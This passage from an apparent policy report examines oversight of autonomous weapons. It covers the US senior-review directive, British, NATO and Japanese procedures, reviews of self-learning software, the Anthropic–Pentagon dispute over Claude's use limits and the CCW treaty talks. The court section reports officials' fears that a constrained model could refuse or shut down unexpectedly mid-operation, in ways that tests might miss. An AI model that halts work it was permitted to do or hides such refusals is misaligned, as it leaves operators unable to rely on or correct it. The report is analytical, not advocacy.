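| Risk | The design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target | Monitoring is in place, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves |
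| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The second approval is stricter because it requires a demonstration. A team could meet this requirement by showing that crews catch errors planted in a simulator, as the research on supervision suggests they should. But the directive does not specify how many errors a crew must catch, so the three officials decide what counts as a demonstration.

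Limits on time and area work in a similar way. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must stop or request further operator input. Suppose a commander gives a munition 30 minutes to search a valley and the enemy jams its link. When the time runs out, the munition cannot request input, so it must stop. This is a good default, but a commander who intends a six-hour search over a town can also comply with it.

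The testing rules apply however the department buys the weapon, including through a fast-track purchase. Testers must try the system against an enemy that adapts and look for unexpected behaviour. When engineers change the software, testers must check that the safety features still work, and any new operating state may need its own tests.

None of these tests has a pass mark. They should give "sufficient confidence" and reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The directive distinguishes these levels from the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never fired would carry the least risk. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but does not specify any.

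### Waivers and the review's record

The deputy secretary of defense can waive both rounds of senior approval "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who take part in the reviews. The weapon must still be tested and its legality reviewed. The directive does not define urgency or specify when a waiver expires.

The policy also lists no penalties. If the three officials refuse approval, the department must not develop or field the weapon, and a commander who ignored them would presumably face the usual consequences of breaking departmental policy. Enforcement depends on superiors who may want the weapon. A working group advises on the reviews and, on request, on whether a weapon needs one, but all its members are federal employees or serving officers.

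When the new edition appeared, Breaking Defense (2023) recalled a spokesperson telling it in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. It suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the review, an official would not comment on individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The group also asked for clarity about who decides whether a weapon needs review. This matters because a programme could avoid the three officials by classifying its weapon as exempt.

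### The directive in late 2026

The presidential order of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that passed on 3 September. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 edition is still the latest public version.

The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has reorganised its work on autonomous systems. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems, who reports directly to the department's leadership. In November he issued guidance to reform the department's slow approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). By December an internal memo had set deadlines for the Autonomous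 Warfare Command he had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). These measures concern organisation and speed, and don't in themselves repeal the senior review. Many counter-drone weapons would be exempt from that review anyway, because they defend bases and ships against objects.

In the department's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts the clause can no longer forbid a use that the law allows. The remaining limits come from the law and the department's own policies, and the department can rewrite or waive its policies.

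Congress has added some oversight but has not written the senior review into law. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the department to tell the defence committees when it changes the directive. The 2025 act requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires notice of waivers. Legislators should therefore learn more than the public about how the department uses the procedure, but these laws don't give them a vote on any particular weapon.

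### Britain, NATO and Japan

In Britain, JSP 936 ties approval to risk rather than to the type of weapon. Each major part of UK defence appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how that part applies the rules. Project teams assess the ethical risks of their system, and riskier systems need approval from someone more senior. The most serious cases go to the ministry's top officials or to ministers.

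A tool that recommends targets would not need senior review in the United States unless it counted as part of an autonomous weapon, while in Britain it could reach a minister if the team rated its risk highly enough. But the people who give the first rating usually want the project to go ahead, and if they rate the risk low, no one senior reviews it. The American categories leave less room for optimistic ratings, though they cover far less. JSP 936, like the American directive, relies on the ministry to enforce the rules on itself.

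NATO has no comparable power over its members' weapons, because the Allies own and approve nearly all of them. Its defence ministers created the Data and AI Review Board in October 2022 to help apply the six principles of responsible use. The board's first task was to develop a certification standard, due by the end of 2023, that would let companies and public bodies check new AI projects against those principles. A common standard could save a supplier from proving the same thing to each ally. It could also help one ally judge a system that another has bought, which matters when their forces fight together. The board can advise and set an example, but it cannot stop an ally from fielding an uncertified weapon. There appears to be no public list of certified systems.

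Japan's defence ministry published guidelines in June 2025 for using AI in the research and development of defence equipment. Officials first classify projects as high or low risk by how much the AI's output affects the equipment's destructive power. High-risk projects then undergo a legal and policy review, which rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons and anything that could not comply with international law. A technical review then examines matters such as human responsibility, operators' understanding, bias, reliability and safety.

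Because the Japanese process checks law and policy first, a project that fails on either stops before engineers spend years making it reliable. The Japanese guidelines also exclude lethal weapons that work without human involvement, whereas the American directive allows a weapon that selects and attacks people by itself if the three officials approve it. How strict the Japanese exclusion is depends on how little human involvement the ministry would accept. The guidelines cover research and development, so they offer less protection once a unit has the equipment and wants to use it in a new way.

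### Reviewing a weapon that changes

In a weapons review, the reviewer checks whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, causes unnecessary suffering or breaks a specific ban in its expected uses. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires these reviews, but its own policy requires them too. The conclusion about a rifle stays valid because the rifle will work the same way in ten years. An autonomous weapon does some of the target identification a soldier would otherwise do, so the reviewer also needs to know how often it misidentifies targets and in what conditions.

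Testing can supply that figure for software that stays fixed, but it takes a lot of tests. Suppose reviewers want to be 95% confident that a munition mistakes fewer than one civilian truck in 1,000 for a military one. Even if it never makes a mistake in testing, the number of independent tests (n) they need is:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3,000

After 300 tests without a mistake, reviewers could be confident only that the system's error rate was below about 1 in 100. This result holds only for conditions like those in the tests. If every truck in the trials stood on a dry road in daylight, the reviewers have learned little about how the system performs in rain at night.

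Once engineers retrain the software to recognise a new decoy, the results of the 3,000 tests become less useful because they come from a model the unit no longer uses. Engineers can rerun the stored tests quickly, and the American directive encourages automated tools and simulation for this, but those tests may not include the new decoy.

Software that keeps learning during operations is even harder to review, because there is no fixed version to test and two munitions from the same factory may start to behave differently. A reviewer can examine only the limits on what the software can change through learning. For instance, it might be able to improve its navigation but not change its list of targets or its permitted area. If nobody can guarantee those limits, it is safer to approve one fixed version and review each replacement before use.

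Repeating the full review after every small correction would be impractical, so someone must decide which changes require a new one. The American directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. Because the comparison is with the approved version rather than the most recent one, minor updates can add up to a substantial change, but someone must track them to detect it.

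Reviewers can also attach conditions to their approval. For example, they can clear a munition for use at sea but require a new review before anyone uses it on land. They cannot guarantee that commanders will follow these conditions.

### Anthropic's limits on autonomous warfare

Suppliers can also limit how armed forces use their products through their terms of use. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, had a dispute over such terms.

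American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for defence work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

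In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, the company argued that the lawmakers who wrote existing laws did not foresee what AI makes possible. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

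The department argued mainly that Anthropic should not control military decisions. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He thought those decisions should rest with the president and the American people. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He also objected that officials would have had to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to its limits, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more broadly that a vendor's ability to withhold or change critical technology is a risk even if the vendor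 means no harm.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

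### Two courts and two laws

The courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws define the risk differently. The account below of the appeal ruling draws on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, by two votes to one |
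| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Was Anthropic such a risk? | No; there was no sound basis for expecting sabotage | Yes; the law does not require a bad motive |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The department acted on the refusal of a contract term, not on the company's views |

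In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin gave weight to the government's conduct. Days before he declared Claude's maker a threat, Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin stressed that the department could choose another supplier, but held that it could not impose such sweeping penalties.

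The appeals court asked a narrower question, whether Anthropic could shape Claude so that it would not perform functions the department considered necessary. The majority said the answer "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch", and Lin had found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The appeals judges responded that Anthropic trains each new version and that the department cannot keep using old ones "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges' concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

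Both courts were partly right about the technology. As Lin found, a deployed model stays fixed, so Anthropic could not have changed it during a battle. But a model that is never replaced soon becomes outdated, and the supplier decides what goes into its successor. The department tests each new version before use, but it is unclear how far such tests could reveal a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. Reviewers of a weapon that receives updates face the same problem.

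Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law covers deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that the majority's reading would force the next supplier to accept the defence secretary's terms or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). While the ruling stands, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring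 its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

### How much a company's terms can do

Anthropic's terms were stricter than the government's rules in one respect. The contract prohibited any use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, while Directive 3000.09 allows lethal autonomous weapons that pass the senior review. Contract terms like these can also take effect quickly, without a treaty or a vote in Congress, and the company that trained a model may know its weaknesses better than the customer.

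Contractual limits are a weak means of enforcement. Lin's order describes the limits on defence work as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, read the department's prompts or directly see how the department used Claude. If a unit had connected Claude to an armed drone, Anthropic might have learned of it only from a leak or a news report. This lack of control also weakens the department's claim that Anthropic held a veto, at least over models already in service.

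A customer can also avoid a supplier's terms by choosing another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced within hours of the break that it had agreed to provide AI to the Pentagon. One company's limit therefore protects civilians only if its competitors insist on the same limit or if its product is much better than theirs. The company can also drop the limit when its owners or finances change.

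The department's objection about legitimacy has merit however the courts rule. Voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, and another company might use the same contractual power to block operations for worse reasons. The usual remedy would be legislation prohibiting particular uses, which would bind every supplier and the department itself. An "any lawful use" clause would then exclude those uses, because they would no longer be lawful.

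### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can read and compare most of these procedures, but they rarely see how officials applied them to a particular system.

| Procedure | What outsiders can see | What they generally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| US senior review | The 2023 directive; some reporting duties to Congress | Which weapons officials approved, exempted or waived |
| UK JSP 936 | The directive | Risk ratings and approvals for individual projects |
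| NATO's review board | Its purpose and the six principles | How particular systems measure up |
| Japan's guidelines | The risk categories and review criteria | The evidence behind individual decisions |
| Weapons reviews | The legal duty and some national procedures | Most of the reviews themselves |
| Anthropic's contract limits | The disputed terms and much of the negotiation | How forces actually used Claude |

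Anthropic's dispute is the best documented of these only because the company sued. The lawsuit made internal memos and private emails public, and judges checked both sides' claims against them. A civilian who suspects that officials wrongly exempted a weapon has no comparable way to obtain the records.

Armed forces have a good reason for some of this secrecy. A test report showing that a sensor fails in fog, or mistakes a tractor for a tank, would help an enemy defeat the sensor. That reason does not apply to a yearly public count of the weapons that officials reviewed, exempted, waived and refused, which would reveal nothing about a sensor's weaknesses. The count would at least show whether the American senior review has ever stopped a weapon.

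## Bans, voluntary declarations and the treaty talks

A treaty is harder to undo than a directive the Pentagon can rewrite or a limit a company can drop from its next contract. It can also ban a weapon outright instead of leaving officials to decide whether to approve it. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, but they haven't agreed on what a treaty should ban or whether they need one.

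### What each body would forbid

The ICRC would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict or explain. A clear example would be a munition that continued after launch to learn what counts as a target. The second is weapons that target people. In a working paper for the CCW expert group's last session, in August 2026, the ICRC (2026) described these as systems "designed or used to target humans directly". The words "or used" would cover a gun built to stop vehicles that a commander later set to fire at anyone on foot. The word "directly" seems to exclude weapons aimed at objects with people inside, such as a crewed warship.

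The campaign Stop Killer Robots uses human control as a criterion for banning weapons, while the ICRC uses predictability. The campaign's 2019 treaty proposal would ban weapons that select targets by sensor and cannot be used with meaningful human control, as well as all weapons that use sensors to target people. Human Rights Watch, a member of the campaign, asks for much the same.

The two tests usually produce the same result, but not always. Suppose a munition hunts for radars for a week and cannot be recalled, but its makers have tested it enough to know its error rate precisely. Its effects may be predictable, yet nobody controls it during that week. The campaign could demand a ban on it, while the ICRC would more naturally rule it out by limiting how long such a weapon may operate.

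Britain, France, Germany and Japan each reject some form of "fully autonomous" weapon. NATO's six principles and US Directive 3000.09 contain no such refusal.

### How a definition can empty a ban

China's position shows how much the scope of a ban depends on how the weapons are defined. In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using, but not developing, fully autonomous lethal weapons. In a paper for the CCW that year, it listed five basic characteristics of such weapons, and in 2022 it used much the same list to describe the "unacceptable" systems that states should prohibit.

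A sentry gun at a border post might detect people by heat and movement, fire without waiting for a command, and have an off switch.

| China's characteristic | Does the sentry gun have it? |
|---|---|
| It is lethal | Yes |
| No human intervenes or has control during the whole task | Arguably, if nobody is watching |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | No; it has an off switch |
| It kills regardless of conditions and targets | No; it fires only at people in one zone |
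| It learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations | No; its software is fixed |

Most readers take the ban to cover only weapons that have all five characteristics. The gun would be exempt just because it has an off switch, and few armies would want a weapon that they could not stop. A weapon that kills regardless of its target is already unlawful. China left its list open to further characteristics, but each addition would narrow the ban further. Weapons outside the list would still have to comply with humanitarian law, and China treats them as acceptable if people keep control of them.

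Russia's definition has a different gap. In its papers for the CCW, Russia defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a fully autonomous uncrewed device, "other than ordnance", that carries out missions without an operator being involved in any way. Loitering munitions, among the most common candidates for regulation, are arguably ordnance and would then be excluded. For now this matters little, since Russia opposes new prohibitions anyway. It maintains that each state should choose its own form of human control. At the CCW's conference in November 2026, according to Jurist, Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs the technology. It also cited one of its earlier papers, under which the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

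By contrast, the CCW's expert group has chosen a wide definition. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand, or if it can be used only to damage objects.

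By September 2026 the definition depended on what a system "is capable of". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said delegates had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's purpose or main function. An air-defence battery with an automatic mode would therefore count even if its makers meant crews to fire it by hand. The chair also explained an exception for weapons sent against a particular formation that their users have identified, which is much like the American exception for semi-autonomous weapons.

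A definition this wide makes a total ban unrealistic, because it covers defensive guns that navies have relied on for decades. Supporters of a treaty therefore mostly propose banning some of these weapons and regulating the rest. States could still narrow the definition, since the December draft left open the option of excluding certain types of system later.

The next table applies each position to the sentry gun.

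| Body | What it would forbid | The sentry gun |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people | Forbidden |
| Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch | Weapons without meaningful human control and those that target people | Forbidden |
| Germany | Lethal systems outside meaningful human control | Unclear; depends on how much control an off switch provides |
| France | Lethal weapons wholly outside human control and the chain of command | Probably allowed, if an officer answers for it |
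| United Kingdom | For its own forces, weapons without context-appropriate human involvement | Depends on what the government considers appropriate |
| China | Weapons with all five characteristics | Allowed |
| Russia | Nothing beyond existing law | Allowed, if its use is lawful |
| United States | Nothing beyond existing law | Allowed, with senior approval |
| NATO | Nothing beyond existing law | Left to each ally |

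### Voluntary commitments

While the treaty talks continued, governments agreed on several sets of non-binding principles. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) traces their development. The CCW's expert group affirmed ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019, when the convention's member states endorsed them all. Under these principles, humanitarian law continues to apply fully, people cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine, and forces operate weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. States should also assess risks and take steps to reduce them.

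Some of the eleven principles concern "weapons", others "lethal autonomous weapon systems" and others "emerging technologies" in that area. Liivoja calls one of the longer combinations "an affront to the English language". The inconsistency matters in practice because a government could accept that its new drone is a weapon system but deny that it involves an emerging technology.

The United States sponsored the Political Declaration on military AI in 2023. It covers all military AI, including the decision-support systems that the CCW talks exclude. It lists measures such as well-defined uses, testing, training and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. About 60 states had endorsed it by November 2024, but China and Russia had not.

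The Netherlands and South Korea led a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. The first was in The Hague in 2023 and the second in Seoul in 2024, and each produced a declaration with about 60 supporters. The third met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its outcome document affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, but only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed it. The endorsers included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

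| Instrument | Supporters | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | All member states, by consensus | None |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | About 60 by November 2024, including the United States | China, Russia |
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | About 60, including the United States and China | Russia |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | About 60, including the United States | China, Russia |
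| REAIM outcome, February 2026 | 35 | United States, China, Russia |

Voluntary texts can cover more systems than a weapons treaty, and a government can adopt them without a vote in its parliament. It can also stop supporting them without breaking any rule. The United States backed the first two REAIM documents but declined the third, although it was no more binding than the others. The guiding principles have kept the widest support but are also the least demanding.

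### Which principles the law already contains

Liivoja's main contribution is to identify which of these principles would repeat existing law if a treaty copied them, and which would create new duties. The comparison covers the principles of the United States, Britain, NATO and Singapore, as well as the CCW's guiding principles, the Political Declaration and the 2024 REAIM document.

| Principle | Relation to existing law |
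|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Repeats the duty to obey the law |
| Human-centricity | Goes well beyond the law; the British version also considers effects such as loss of skills |
| Human involvement | Follows indirectly from other duties; no rule sets the degree or timing |
| Responsibility for consequences | Closely linked; states must already prosecute grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions |
| Reducing bias and harm | Wider than the law, which deals mainly with harm to civilians from attacks |
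| Understanding a system | No general rule, but users cannot take proper precautions without it |
| Traceability | Probably not a legal duty, though useful for investigating mistakes |
| Reliability | No express rule, but an unreliable weapon makes precautions very difficult |
| Governability | No single matching rule; it overlaps with the duty to cancel an unlawful attack |

The entries on governability and reliability show why the labels alone are a poor guide. A weapon that often hits friendly troops would fail the principle of governability, but humanitarian law does not protect soldiers from their own side's fire. Human rights law may protect them in some cases. Liivoja notes that courts have treated inadequate equipment that contributes to a soldier's death as a possible breach of the right to life. By contrast, if a weapon behaves unexpectedly and nobody can switch it off, its users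 may already be breaking humanitarian law, because they cannot limit its effects.

Liivoja doubts that the documents do much to clarify the law on human involvement, beyond extending that involvement over a system's whole life. Phrases such as "appropriate human involvement" leave as much unclear as they clarify. Liivoja suggests that a general rule may only be able to require as much human control and judgment as people and states need to meet their legal obligations. This is accurate but circular, and a commander would still have to work out how much that is.

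None of the seven documents has a separate principle of predictability, although the ICRC would use predictability to decide which autonomous weapons to ban. Governments may regard it as part of reliability, but a weapon can reliably hit whatever matches its target profile even if its user cannot predict what that will be. In a busy port, for example, a munition might identify every patrol boat correctly, but its commander could still not know which one it would strike or who would be next to it.

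Liivoja argues that CCW diplomats should explain each principle and state how it relates to existing law, rather than import the principles as a list of labels.

### Human control in the CCW draft

The CCW's expert group settled on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It combines Britain's adjective, "context-appropriate", with Washington's preferred noun, "judgement", and campaigners' preferred noun, "control". Getting "control" into the text took years. At an earlier session, Russia and the United States objected to references to human control as a critical issue, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. The agreed phrase leaves out "meaningful", and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a discussion on the margins of the September 2026 session whose title refers to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

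In the December 2025 draft, this judgement and control is "needed" to make sure that a weapon's use and effects comply with international law. The purpose is therefore mainly legal, and ethics appears only as something that deserves "due regard". States should provide the judgement and control through five measures:

- A responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations.
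- Limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects.
- A bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning during use.
- Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, or both.
- Use within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

The draft does not settle the dispute between Article 36 and its critics over when human judgment must take place. A person must make the legal assessment, but might do so only once, before a mission with many strikes. The draft also does not require live supervision, because a self-destruct mechanism can replace an operator who can intervene. The measures are worded as things states "should" do, so a government that skipped one could argue that it had achieved the same control by other means.

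The prohibitions use firmer language but would change little for an army that already obeys the law. The draft forbids autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use lawfully. It also forbids directing an autonomous weapon at civilians, or using one whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. The main addition may be a ban on making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. This ban would apply before anyone had used the weapon in an attack.

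The December draft keeps part of the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons in its rule on effects that users cannot anticipate. It omits the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, although the fifth measure's limit to "military objects" would prevent a weapon from being set to target soldiers on foot, if states treated the limit as strict. When delegates discussed the draft in January 2026, some complained that it had lost earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. One delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow for human control, which would have made control a condition for having the weapon as well as a goal for its users.

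The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told the committee preparing the November conference. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress in the talks, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

States adopted the text by consensus but did not all agree on its effect. On the day of adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. In its view, the references to judgment and control set no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Even where the text uses "must", Türkiye would treat the duty as applying only so far as each state is already bound. Türkiye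 is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on this reading the passage on legal reviews would not oblige it to carry out the reviews that the protocol requires.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, and the CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what should follow. Supporters of a treaty proposed two timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador who was to lead the discussion suggested 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

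Several figures for the support behind a treaty circulated that autumn, and they measure different things.

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiating on the basis of the expert group's draft |
| September 2026 | More than 70 | The same |
| 22 October 2026 | 50 | A strict mandate to negotiate |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | A resolution at the United Nations |
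| November 2026 | 98 | A binding instrument, or being open to negotiating one |

The first two figures come from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which tracks the subject for campaigners. The last comes from the Stop Killer Robots campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That headline slightly overstates the count, which Jurist describes as states supporting or open to a binding instrument. Even the lower figures are substantial, but a vote for a UN resolution commits a government to much less than a call for negotiations with a deadline does.

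The CCW acts by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop a proposal, regardless of these numbers. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed over the week. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but news reports match the article's account of the outcome.

| Stage | What the proposal said |
|---|---|
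| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
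| Saturday, 3:30 | "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"; "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

Russia had blocked the agenda on the Monday. By the end, it reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing any negotiations. According to Løvold, the United States also worked to weaken the text. The session ended shortly before five in the morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

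The conference then gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that states put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished, when the group will recommend one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives the same deadline and also reports no commitment to binding rules.

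Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots complained that states had watered the mandate down. The Swiss have a modest point, because in 2023 states had asked the group only for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and now they want the instrument itself. But the group could spend two years writing detailed rules and then fail to make them binding because one state objected. The new mandate also does not guarantee that the instrument will prohibit anything.

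### How NATO members divided

NATO members took different positions in Geneva. Belgium was among the seven states that pressed for a treaty within a year. France, Germany and Italy joined the 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Britain did not join them. The United States, like Russia and Israel, opposed a timetable for binding rules, and it largely wanted to leave controls to individual states. The Netherlands had chaired the expert group and produced the draft that others wanted to negotiate on.

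Türkiye was the most explicit of the doubters in September, saying the expert group's work should neither lead to a legally binding instrument nor serve as the basis for one.

These positions only loosely match the wording each ally uses at home. France signed the same call as Germany, although its own standard is more permissive, while Britain, which accepts meaningful human control as a goal, did not join the group. An ally's view of how much control is right evidently does not determine whether it wants other governments to have a say.

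These countries have all adopted NATO's principles, which are general enough for all of them to support. A binding protocol could divide them. If Germany accepted a ban on weapons that target people and the United States did not, German officers in a joint headquarters would need to know whether they could plan a mission that used such a weapon from the American arsenal. Allies already face a similar problem with cluster munitions, which some members have banned and others have kept.

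### The arguments over binding rules

Opponents of a treaty point out that existing humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons, even under the CCW's draft. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded market commits a crime under current law. They argue that new rules would either repeat that law or restrict weapons that forces could use lawfully.

Supporters answer that the law's drafters assumed people would make the decisions in an attack. Liivoja's analysis supports them on one point. The existing duties cannot be met without a good deal of human control, but they do not specify how much, or when. Two governments can therefore both claim to obey the law while one approves each target and the other lets a weapon search for and attack targets for a week. A treaty could settle that difference, but the December draft would not. The strength of the supporters' argument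 therefore depends on diplomats agreeing to more specific terms than they have so far.

The United States prefers voluntary norms because they can change as the technology changes, and states that would never sign a treaty may accept them. But support for the documents issued at the REAIM summits fell from about 60 states to 35, and the United States was among those that did not endorse the latest one, which weakens the case for voluntary norms. States can also withdraw from a treaty, but withdrawal is a formal and public act that a government has to justify.

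Another objection is that a treaty would restrain only the states that least need it. If Russia refused to join, a NATO member that gave up autonomous weapons could face an enemy that had kept them. Campaigners point to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the CCW. Neither Russia nor the United States joined, yet legal trade in the mines almost stopped. That precedent has weakened since 2025, because five NATO members that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) have withdrawn from the mine treaty for fear of an attack. States under threat may be equally reluctant to give up drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio links.

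In a more encouraging precedent, the CCW's members banned lasers designed to blind people in 1995, before any army depended on them, and the United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban. Autonomous weapons are harder to deal with because forces already value them for defence and several countries are investing heavily in more. The best reason for urgency is that with each year of delay, more armed forces acquire equipment that a strict rule would oblige them to scrap. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the conference that inaction would leave civilians exposed to rapidly advancing technology.

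A ban on weapons that target people would probably require armed forces to give up less than a ban on autonomy in general, because it would leave ship defences, anti-drone guns and anti-tank munitions in service, subject to other limits. It would also be simpler to state than a required degree of control. Opponents can reply that infantry are lawful targets and that an army short of soldiers may want a machine to guard a trench. The disagreement is then less about definitions than about whether a sensor reading should ever determine that a particular person is shot.

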